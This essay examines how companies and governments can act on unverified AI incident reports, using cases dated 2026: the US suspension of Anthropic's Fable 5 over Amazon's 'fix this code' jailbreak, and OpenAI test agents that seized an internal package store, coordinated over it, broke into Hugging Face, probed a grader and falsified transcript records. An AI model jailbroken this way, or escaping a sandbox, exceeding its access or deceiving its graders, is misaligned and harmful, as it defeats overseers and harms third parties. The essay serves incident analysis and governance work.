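# Deciding in advance how to act on AI incident reports that may be false

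## What is an AI incident report, and why can its truth stay unknown when a decision is due?

An AI incident report is a claim that an AI system has behaved dangerously, or that someone could make it do so. Anyone can send one, from an engineer at the company that built the system to a customer or a foreign government. Many AI systems now work as agents that browse websites, run programs and send messages by themselves, often for hours and with little supervision. A company or government that receives a report about such a system may have to decide what to do before anyone can find out whether the report is true. It can improvise, or it can decide in advance what evidence will lead to what action and who will carry it out.

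Reports that sound far-fetched are sometimes true. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its infrastructure. Days later, the AI developer OpenAI revealed that its models had carried out the attack (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, in the newsletter *AISN #78*). ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) called it "the kind of development once seen only in science fiction". PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* covers a similar admission that summer by a second developer, Anthropic.

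### The basic terms

People who collect AI incidents disagree about what counts as one. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts "an alleged harm or near harm event", so an allegation is enough. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, requires actual harm and calls events that could plausibly lead to harm "hazards". *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts both harmful events and near misses as incidents.

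For emergencies, it helps to distinguish incidents from near-misses without waiting to see whether anyone is injured. An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or breaks the limits its operator set. The US government's formal definition of a "control incident" likewise covers breaches that affect nobody outside the company. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an incident in which an Anthropic model under test could not load a practice copy of a US visa form, found the real one on a State Department website, and filed 20 incomplete applications there. A near-miss is an event that did not become an incident but made one foreseeable or imminent. If a network filter had stopped the model before it reached the live website, that would have been a near-miss.

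An AI incident report is a claim that an incident happened, and the claim may be false. A customer who writes that a company's AI support agent emailed her records to a stranger has made an incident report, whether or not the agent did so.

A trigger is the evidence that sets off a given action under a rule fixed beforehand, such as an alert that a file the size of a model's weights is leaving the company's network. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds them can run it. A pre-committed rule ties the trigger to the action and names who acts. For example, if that alert sounds, the security officer on duty cuts the outgoing connection within ten minutes. The decision window is the time left to prevent the harm. If copying the weights takes four hours and one hour has passed, the window for stopping the copy is three hours.

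### An invented report

Suppose an anonymous message arrives through an AI company's public reporting form at 6:40 on a Friday evening. The writer says the company's newest, unreleased model copied itself out of the company's servers the night before, and attaches three screenshots. The first shows a terminal window with commands that seem to send very large files to an outside address. The second shows a passage of the model's reasoning about staying in operation. The third shows a chat in which one engineer asks another to keep the matter quiet until Monday. The writer has left no way to reply.

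Real companies keep channels open for reports from outsiders. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists a public form for reporting security vulnerabilities. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends such channels.

If the message is true, almost anyone would consider the matter grave. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes a sequence of tests for deciding which incidents need an international response. It recommends immediate escalation for three kinds of event, even if no one has confirmed harm: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft or escape of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control. The invented message alleges the last two. But the tests are for sorting events, and on Friday evening the company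 has only someone's claim and three pictures to suggest that one occurred.

### Who reports, and what each can show

The company that runs an AI system usually has the best records of an incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator would want after an agent goes wrong: its activity logs, documentation of the system, information about the tools it used, and its chain of thought, the text a model produces while working through a task. Public databases usually lack this material because companies contribute voluntarily and some of it is sensitive.

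A company's automated monitors draw on these records and can raise an alarm within seconds, but they also miss things. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of production incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. The figure is a rough guide at best, because a production incident need not involve dangerous behavior, but it is a reason not to treat the absence of an alarm as proof that nothing happened.

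Employees can reveal things that no log contains, such as that a manager skipped a test or that a team had seen an earlier warning. But they may know only part of what happened. For example, an engineer who notices a huge file transfer may not know that another department ordered it.

Outside researchers provide the strongest evidence on the second half of the definition, what someone could make a system do. Ezell and colleagues describe a team that got Microsoft's Copilot assistant to reveal sensitive user information, without the user's knowledge, by planting instructions in an email. Other people can repeat a demonstration like that, so it is good evidence of a weakness, but it provides little evidence about whether any attacker has used that weakness. A rival company can run the same kind of test on any model it can access, and it has an obvious interest in the result.

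Customers and victims see the damage. For example, Hugging Face could describe an attack on its own machines before OpenAI had publicly identified the attacker. According to Sidhu and colleagues, some harms are spread so thinly that only reports from the people affected will reveal them.

Governments can draw on intelligence and compare several companies' accounts, but they rely heavily on a company to learn what happened inside it. In a 2026 follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic for a second time whether anyone had noticed anomalous activity in its test environments before July 23, and whether anyone had collected the network logs. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that detection depended on developers' own testing and monitoring, with limited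 checking by independent evaluators.

AI models now produce reports too, and these are not always reliable. Hoefer recounts that in July 2026 an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. BGR's 2025 coverage of the Claude 4 release had already quoted Anthropic's warning that a model that reports wrongdoing on its own initiative may err when users give it incomplete or misleading information. A model's report is therefore a lead that someone has to check against records the model did not write.

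Several reporters are more useful than one if they have independent information. Wei and Heim give an example from aviation, where air traffic employees supplied 7% of the reports of collisions between aircraft and wildlife in a US government database, and added information to another 7% that others had already submitted. Corroboration is support from a second source that does not depend on the first. A cloud provider that found an unexplained copy of the model on its machines would provide strong corroboration, while ten newspapers printing the same three screenshots would provide none.

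### Four ways a report can mislead

The anonymous message may be fabricated. If so, no copying took place, and the writer made the screenshots in an image editor or staged them by typing the commands into a terminal.

The report may be exaggerated. Perhaps the model did try to copy its weights inside a sealed test environment and the network controls stopped it, but the writer reported that it escaped. A company that dismissed the whole report because part of it was false would lose a warning it needed.

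A report may be ambiguous even if every image in it is authentic. The commands on the screen could belong to an escape, a routine backup, or a test in which evaluators told the model to try to get out. Hoefer notes that headlines about a model someone tricked into misbehaving can look much like headlines about a model that crossed a boundary unprompted, though the events are very different. A screenshot that begins after the instructions were typed omits the line readers would need to tell these events apart.

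The writer may also be honestly mistaken. For example, an employee who does not know that the company has just rented a new data center might see the model's weights moving to an unfamiliar address and conclude that the model has escaped. Unlike the sender of ambiguous material, this employee has a definite belief about what happened.

Each possibility calls for a different check. Forensic work on the images might expose a forgery but wouldn't reveal a sincere misunderstanding, which a five-minute conversation with the data center team could clear up. More than one possibility can also be true of the same report, since a forged chat can accompany a real terminal window. A false alarm is a report of danger where there is none, whatever the sender's motive, so the honest employee and the forger can both cause one.

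### What "unresolvable" means

For a decision-maker, a report is unresolvable when nobody can establish whether it is true before the decision is due, even if someone may well do so later. Network records, the engineers' testimony and a search of outside servers might show by the middle of next week whether the model copied itself on Thursday night, but that is too late if the company has to act by midnight.

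Disclosures from 2026 give some idea of how long the facts can take to emerge. OpenAI named its own models as the source of the Hugging Face attack within days, but published its full technical report on August 26, almost six weeks after Hugging Face's announcement, so the question of whose models were involved was settled much sooner than the rest. In the Philadelphia case, by Hoefer's account, the model sent its tip in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard from the company in early October. The police complained about the delay. With delays like this, the time to act can pass before there is any report to consider.

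The length of the window depends on the harm and the action being considered, not on how long an investigation takes. Several windows can run at once. If the model in the invented case did copy itself on Thursday, it is too late by Friday evening to interrupt that transfer. The company might still find the outside server and have its owner switch it off. It can still prevent a second copy, and it can save its network logs if it acts before the system overwrites them. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger, which suggests that some of these windows are short. They keep running while the company waits for more evidence.

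### The range of emergency actions

An emergency action is a step that a company or government takes before anyone has established the facts. The list below runs from mildest to most drastic, but the order is only approximate. Halting training, for example, may cost a company a great deal of money without inconveniencing any customers.

| Action | What it does | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve logs | Protects records from deletion or alteration | Yes, by deleting the copies later; records lost through delay do not come back |
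| Restrict access | Cuts off accounts, tools or network connections | Yes, though interrupted work may be lost |
| Pause a test | Stops an evaluation while people look at it | Usually, if the state of the test was saved |
| Suspend a model | Stops the model for all users for a time | Yes, but not the disruption to people who relied on it |
| Withdraw a model | Removes it from use with no date for its return | In part; customers may have left, and published weights stay in circulation |
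| Halt training | Stops the making of a new model | Usually, from a saved checkpoint; the lost time is gone |

Companies and governments have already used or planned for much of this range of responses. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to build mechanisms to rapidly "block, contain, or terminate" an agent's activity. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, as saying that it "may" revoke the accounts involved in a dangerous event or temporarily shut a system down completely. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI quarantined the model at the center of it and delayed its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards, according to the letter from the Office of Rep. Casar. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to withdraw two models over a report whose meaning was disputed.

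Most of these steps are technically reversible, since an engineer can switch the system back on, but deciding to do so requires separate evidence. NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work. If the original report remains unresolved, that evidence may take a long time to gather, and a pause meant for a weekend can last much longer.

### The four outcomes

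The report is either true or false, and the recipient either acts on it or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. These are easiest to see for a single action, such as suspending the model in the invented case.

| | The report is true | The report is false |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend the model | The company may prevent further harm | Users lose the model although there was no danger |
| Wait | A miss: the danger is real and nobody acts in time | Work continues and no harm follows |

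Missing a real escape could be very bad, because a copy of the model on an unknown machine is outside the company's control and every later remedy depends on finding it. Gomez and colleagues treat irreversibility as a reason to escalate in its own right. They ask in turn whether people could contain the event, regain control, repair the technical damage and restore what society has lost. An escaped copy that nobody can locate fails the first of these tests, because people can't contain it.

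Acting on a false report can also harm people who had no part in the decision. The unreleased model in the example has few users, so suspending it would mostly delay the company's own research. Suspending a widely used model could make people less safe, because a hospital may depend on it for paperwork and a security team may be using it to repair flaws before criminals find them.

Acting on a true report may not prevent harm. If the company suspended the model on its own servers, a copy elsewhere would keep running, and the engineers who might have traced that copy could be working on the shutdown instead. The company also may not learn afterward whether the report was true. If it suspends the model and no copy ever turns up, the message may have been forged, or the model may have tried to escape and failed before the suspension stopped it from trying again.

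## What happened when the US government acted on a disputed report in June 2026?

On Friday, June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals worldwide access to its two newest models, and that evening the company switched them off for everyone. Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around the safeguards on one of the models. Anthropic agreed that the researchers had obtained something its safeguards normally block, but how dangerous it was remained in dispute when the government acted.

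### The release and the Amazon report

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days earlier, on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with several layers of protection. One layer consists of classifiers, which are small AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic tuned them to block many harmless requests as well, so that someone who got slightly past them would still be unlikely to reach anything dangerous.

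A jailbreak is a way around such safeguards. A narrow one unlocks a particular behavior, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of behaviors. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that its own teams, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable before its release, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. People close to the matter told the Financial Times that agencies inside the Commerce Department had approved the launch, as reported in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*.

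The fullest public description of Amazon's finding comes from Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the researchers' paper at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers took open-source code with known flaws, added new code with planted flaws, and asked Fable to "review the code for security issues". Fable refused, but it complied when they asked it to "fix this code". Through several manual steps, they turned its output into scripts that test the repairs. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that an attacker could use the same process, because a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. Anthropic later acknowledged that in one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

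Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies much of its cloud computing, so it stood to lose money if the government punished the company. That makes its warning somewhat more credible than a rival's would have been. Amazon also had ordinary reasons to test Fable. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Hendrix (2026), in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, that Amazon runs Anthropic's models for its own customers and shares responsibility for their safety. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reports another explanation from an anonymous source, that the White House had asked Amazon to look for a jailbreak.

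Amazon took its findings to Anthropic first. On June 12 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke with US officials, and accounts of that conversation conflict. A White House official told WIRED that Jassy had called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about Fable's vulnerabilities. The Financial Times's sources said he had raised concerns about advanced models in general. If WIRED's source is right, Bessent heard about the findings from someone who had not run the experiment himself.

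### The order of June 12

Officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. A source close to the company said in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that officials gave no details on the first call and only asked the company to take the model down within 90 minutes. Anthropic did not take it down, and at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

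Lutnick told Anthropic that it now needed a license to export either model "to any destination worldwide" or to transfer it to any foreign person, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He said he feared that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. But he didn't describe the flaw. Anthropic said that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a potential narrow jailbreak, although the company had by then reviewed a written report that it believed was behind the order.

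The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including many of Anthropic's own employees. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality as they logged on, so it disabled both models for all of them. Lutnick evidently expected this. In a Wall Street Journal account that Mowshowitz quotes, he replied "That's the point" when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told him the order meant the company couldn't make the model available.

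It is still unclear how much the government had checked for itself. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, testified in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not have to. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members of Congress asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models. But the economist Sam Hammond said on The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM #3* that officials had barred CAISI from meetings and from publishing research while non-technical offices made the decisions. Neither man said whether anyone in government had tried the Amazon technique before Lutnick sent his letter.

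### Two accounts of the flaw

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who still co-chaired the president's council of science advisers, gave the administration's side in a post on Saturday, June 13, which Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* summarizes. Sacks said a partner trusted by both the government and Anthropic had shown a way through the barrier between Fable and the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. He said the administration asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks argued that a company that had lobbied to have Mythos regulated as a cyberweapon could hardly call a way into it minor, and he accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. He wrote that the government had acted "reluctantly" and would lift the order once Anthropic fixed the problem.

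According to the summary in Shortform's *World's First Trillionaire, Anthropic Fable Banned, The New Oligarchs, Iran Peace Deal* (2026), Sacks later said on the All-In podcast that Anthropic had extended Mythos to about 50 companies without consulting the White House, and that officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecom company, of ties to China. He said Bessent then called Amodei personally to ask for a temporary removal, and Amodei played down the danger. If this is accurate, officials already doubted Anthropic's judgment when the Amazon report arrived, and the company's response on Friday confirmed their doubts.

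Anthropic said the demonstration had turned up only a few simple flaws that were already public, and that other companies' models could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so a government that recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases. The company supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything, and told Fox Business that its executives had been in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

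Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, wrote in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the two accounts could not both be true and that no public information showed which one was. The disagreement over the refusal may be partly a misunderstanding. An executive who answers a 90-minute demand with "this isn't serious" may think he is opening a discussion, while the official hears a refusal. Only a record of the calls could settle that. But people can test the disagreement over the flaw by running the same prompts on Fable and on other models and comparing the results.

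### The tests and the return of the models

Moussouris was the first outsider to comment, and she sided firmly with Anthropic. She wrote that defenders find, fix and test flaws every day, and that nobody could remove that ability from Fable without making it worse at defense. Anthropic had chosen her as a reviewer, which is a reason for some caution, though she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). She also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, but the administration still distrusted her. Kahn reports that an official described her to Axios as a "radical Democrat", which had no bearing on what the prompts did. The shutdown had made it hard for other outside researchers to check her account because they could no longer use Fable.

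Talks continued almost daily. CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director joined a meeting on June 15, and Lutnick phoned in from the G7 summit in France, according to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*. On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable, which remained unavailable. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organizations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned to the public the next day.

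Anthropic published its comparison with other models on June 30. By its account, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities that Fable had found in the Amazon report. Anthropic also tried to reproduce the single demonstration of an exploit, and all eight models it tested succeeded:

- Anthropic's own Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8
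- OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5
- Moonshot's Kimi K2.7

These results are strong evidence that the output in the report was unremarkable, even though they come from the company with the most to gain from that conclusion. They are weaker evidence about what else the technique might have made Fable do. Mowshowitz proposed an experiment that would have tested this. Testers would take real, unrepaired software in which Mythos had found a serious flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not find, and see whether someone using Fable with the Amazon prompts could find it. If Fable did no better than the other two, the jailbreak was harmless in practice.

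Before Fable returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic also wrote that CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's account is accurate, the government's own testers had a high opinion of the safeguards in place when Lutnick issued the order.

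Lutnick said his department had evaluated the risks "now presented" by the models, and Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. DW reported that Lutnick credited commitments from Anthropic, including a promise to look for security risks proactively. The Amazon report seems to have been a true finding that was exaggerated before it reached the people who acted on it. The public evidence favors Anthropic on how serious the flaw was, but it is much less useful for judging whether the company handled that Friday well.

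### An export rule used to recall a product

The June 2 executive order on AI security had set up only a voluntary scheme for developers to show new models to the government before release. It gave the government no way to stop a model, so Lutnick turned to export law. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), he cited two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows the Commerce Department to tell a particular company that it needs a license if there is an unacceptable risk that its product will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

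Lawyers call the resulting document an "is informed" letter. It takes effect immediately, without public comment, and the department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, this letter was new in its breadth, because it covered every foreign national anywhere.

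It is also doubtful that using Fable counts as exporting it. When a user in Paris asks it a question, the model's weights stay on the company's servers. Mayer Brown notes that the department had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software of this kind is not an export, and that Congress was considering a bill to change the law. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a likely reply, that foreign laboratories could acquire Fable's abilities by training their own models on its answers. The essay finds this argument weak, because the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States already exclude finished software that an engineer could laboriously reverse-engineer.

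Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more generous to the government and calls the legal framework at least plausible on its face. He suggests that a model's dangerous answers might themselves count as controlled technology, though a ban on all foreign access would then depend on whether Anthropic's filters worked, which was the fact in dispute. He mainly criticizes the letter for applying no standard, and he wants Congress to write one.

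The export control order was also a bad fit for its purpose. It barred noncitizen engineers at Anthropic from working on the models that the government wanted repaired. It took Mythos away from defenders although the reported flaw was in Fable, and it did not cover OpenAI's comparable models. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the Financial Times that export control was "very poorly suited" to the job because it cut off foreign governments just when allies were supposed to be using the models to strengthen their defenses. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order, a week before Lutnick withdrew it.

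### What the shutdown cost

Most users lost little at first, because Fable had been on sale for only three days. Stamos thought this was lucky. He told Hendrix that if the government had pulled Opus 4.8, company systems worldwide would have failed, since few businesses have a tested way to switch to another model.

Security teams had more to lose. More than 80 security executives and experts had signed an open letter of protest by June 14, and nearly 150 had signed by the time Axios published *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They feared that attackers would keep using other models while defenders lost the best one. Krikorian reports that Mozilla's Firefox team had fixed 271 bugs in a single release with the help of an earlier version of Mythos. But he also writes that only 97 of the 1,596 flaws Anthropic had disclosed to open-source projects by late May had been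 patched. If repair is the bottleneck, a two-week interruption in finding new flaws probably did less damage than the signatories implied, though Mythos can help with repairs too.

Allied governments learned how quickly Washington could cut them off. According to reports Mowshowitz collected, the UK asked for an exemption and did not get one, even though its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable. The European Commission had only recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models. Justin Hendrix's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, in Just Security, quotes Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, as warning that a country dependent on foreign technology "can be unplugged overnight". Stamos told The Verge that companies were already signing backup contracts with suppliers outside the United States.

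For anyone designing an incident reporting system, the most worrying effect may be that people report less in future. In *'It's not a jailbreak'* (Ma, 2026), Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies might now be less willing to discuss vulnerabilities with the government. Amazon's researchers had done routine testing and told the developer what they found, which led to a worldwide recall. Lawyers at other companies might well advise their researchers to write less down.

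### The case for acting first

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless, an export attorney, gives the simplest defense of the order. If officials believed that a jailbreak could put hacking abilities in foreign hands, the cautious course was to stop access first and judge the technical merits later. Commerce could restore access, and did so after eighteen days, but nobody could have taken an attack tool back from a foreign intelligence service or undone an attack made with it.

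Officials had grounds for alarm that Friday. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. According to Tom's Hardware, outsiders had used information from a data breach to gain access to the restricted Mythos model in April. The new warning came from a company that both sides trusted. Fable was open to the public, so someone could use the same trick while officials checked the report. The administration said it had asked for a voluntary pause before issuing an order. One official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the model needed to stay locked only until the government had strengthened its own defenses, perhaps a matter of weeks.

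The small scale of Amazon's demonstration doesn't defeat this argument, because a demonstration shows the least that a jailbreak can do. Mowshowitz thought the order absurd, but he gives the best reply to people who dismissed the finding as trivial. If a bear leaves its cage and eats two flowers, he says, you should worry about the loose bear, not the flowers. He didn't think the bear was loose in this case. But he believes the White House needs the power to have a model taken offline and deserves some deference when it declares an emergency, and he thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable down that evening and argued afterward.

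William Reinsch, a former head of US export controls, expresses more limited sympathy for the government in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*. He explains that officials risk letting adversaries obtain dangerous technology if they control too little, but controlling too much damages their own industry and pushes buyers toward foreign substitutes. He sees no clear way out and doubts that any technical fix will last.

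This defense works well for a short pause on Fable but less well for the order Lutnick issued. The need for speed explains why he didn't wait for proof on Friday, but not why he included Mythos or why the UK could not have an exemption a week later. The defense also weakens as the days pass, because Anthropic was already saying by June 12 that GPT-5.5 could do the same things, and government testers could have checked that claim over the weekend by giving both models the same code.

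### What a rule would have had to specify

Stamos compared the order with the grounding of an airliner. When the Federal Aviation Administration grounds a Boeing plane, Boeing knows why and what it must do to get the plane flying again, but Anthropic knew neither. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). Most of the questions were about things that a pre-committed rule would already have settled.

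The rule would have needed a trigger, which officials never publicly chose. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* distinguishes between acting on a capability that no available model already provides and acting on any sensitive capability. If Commerce had adopted the first test, the comparison with GPT-5.5 would have been decisive, and the recall would probably have ended within days. Fable met the second test, but so did most of its competitors. Officials would also have needed some idea of how likely serious harm had to be before they acted, and an agreed way to grade jailbreaks. No such grading method existed, though Anthropic and several partners began drafting one afterward.

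A rule set in advance would have had to make someone responsible for each step. In June, Amazon found the flaw, Jassy and Bessent reportedly discussed it by phone, Lutnick signed the order, and Kessler later said the assessment belonged to CAISI. A rule could have required CAISI to try the reported technique on Fable and on two or three rival models within a day, and to send Anthropic the evidence in writing. The House members asked whether the company had received the factual basis for the government's concern and a chance to fix the problem. A rule would have set how long the company had to fix it and whether the model stayed available in the meantime. Ninety minutes may be right for an attack in progress, but it is very short for settling a dispute about what a test means.

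It would also have had to keep the action no broader than the danger required. For example, officials could have suspended Fable for the public while letting vetted defenders, allied governments and the engineers working on the repair keep access to Mythos. And it would have had to specify which test the model must pass to be restored, who runs that test, and the date the suspension lapses if nobody has shown that the danger is real.

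## Why are claims about a model's behavior hard to check quickly?

The dispute over Fable was easy to check compared with other disputes about AI. Amazon's researchers had written down their prompts, and anyone with access to the model could have tried them. Even so, Anthropic did not publish its comparison with other models until eighteen days after the order. A claim about something a model has already done is usually harder to check, because the event happened once, on private machines, and the developer may hold most of the records. The best-documented example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Both companies investigated it and OpenAI gave outside researchers access, but the published reports still disagree about what the agents were trying to do.

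### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. OpenAI ran the agents in a sandbox, an environment with no direct internet access, and turned off the filters that normally block hacking. The agents could still install software through Artifactory, a package store on OpenAI's network.

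In its August 26 technical report, OpenAI traced the trouble to the spring, when agents in training began leaving notes for each other in Artifactory. On June 27 a security monitor detected suspicious scanning of the internal network. Responders linked it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. A week later Artifactory crashed, and responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing on July 7.

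By the end of July 8, agents had reached the internet and set up a new message board. They later found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed online, and from July 11 to July 13 they ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face cut them off and announced the intrusion on July 16, without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI didn't know either, and contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to find out whether its own data was safe.

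Each company had part of the evidence, and they made the connection on July 20, about a day after a new alert on OpenAI's network. While investigating the alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation.

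### Three accounts of the same attack

In its first public account, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that a combination of its models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain solutions to the test. It named GPT-5.6 Sol and mentioned a more capable unreleased model, but did not say how many agents were involved. OpenAI published its technical report on August 26, the same day that METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, carried out that investigation.

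| | OpenAI, July 21 | OpenAI, August 26 | METR and Redwood Research, August 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | Not given | Not given | About 1,200 on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack |
| Messages | No mention of a message board | A message board, in use in some form since May | Over 70,000 messages and files |
| Days inside Hugging Face | No dates | July 11 to 13 | July 11 to 13 |
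| Period under study | The attack itself | April to late July | June 26 to July 13; OpenAI chose the dates |
| Purpose of the attack | To get the test's solutions | To get the test's solutions | Mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked |
| Falsified records | No mention | Attempts, none of which reached the logs that graders or monitors see | False entries in about 7% of the transcripts |

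The number of agents is no longer in dispute. *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that people had previously believed one or two agents were involved, and that OpenAI confirmed METR's figure, although OpenAI's own report gave none. The number of days of access depends on whether preparation counts. Hugging Face's technical timeline puts the time inside its systems at "roughly two and a half days", which fits OpenAI's record of a first leak early on July 11. But the earliest of the roughly 17,600 attacker actions that Hugging Face recovered dates from July 9, when the agents were still preparing.

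The disagreement about the agents' purpose is more serious. METR found that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. The agents expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject a flag they hadn't earned, so they looked for information about the scorer, although OpenAI had not switched on any such check. OpenAI's report of the same day describes the agents as still trying to steal solutions. The difference matters to anyone deciding what to shut down, because agents that study how to deceive a grader could spoil many tests, while a model that steals an answer key spoils one. METR's version is more convincing because METR relied heavily on tracing messages back to the agents that wrote and read them.

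*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face also had to revise a smaller point in its account, to make clear that the agents had not hacked Modal, a cloud company. They had entered an unsecured application run by one of Modal's customers. Someone who acted on the earlier version might have cut off a supplier that had done nothing wrong.

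OpenAI decided what the outside researchers would study. The seven agreed questions covered the agents' behavior, but not how it arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked, or how well OpenAI had responded. The study also excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued until July 19. METR took no payment apart from about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. But it acknowledged that some of its decisions about wording and redactions reflected its desire not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

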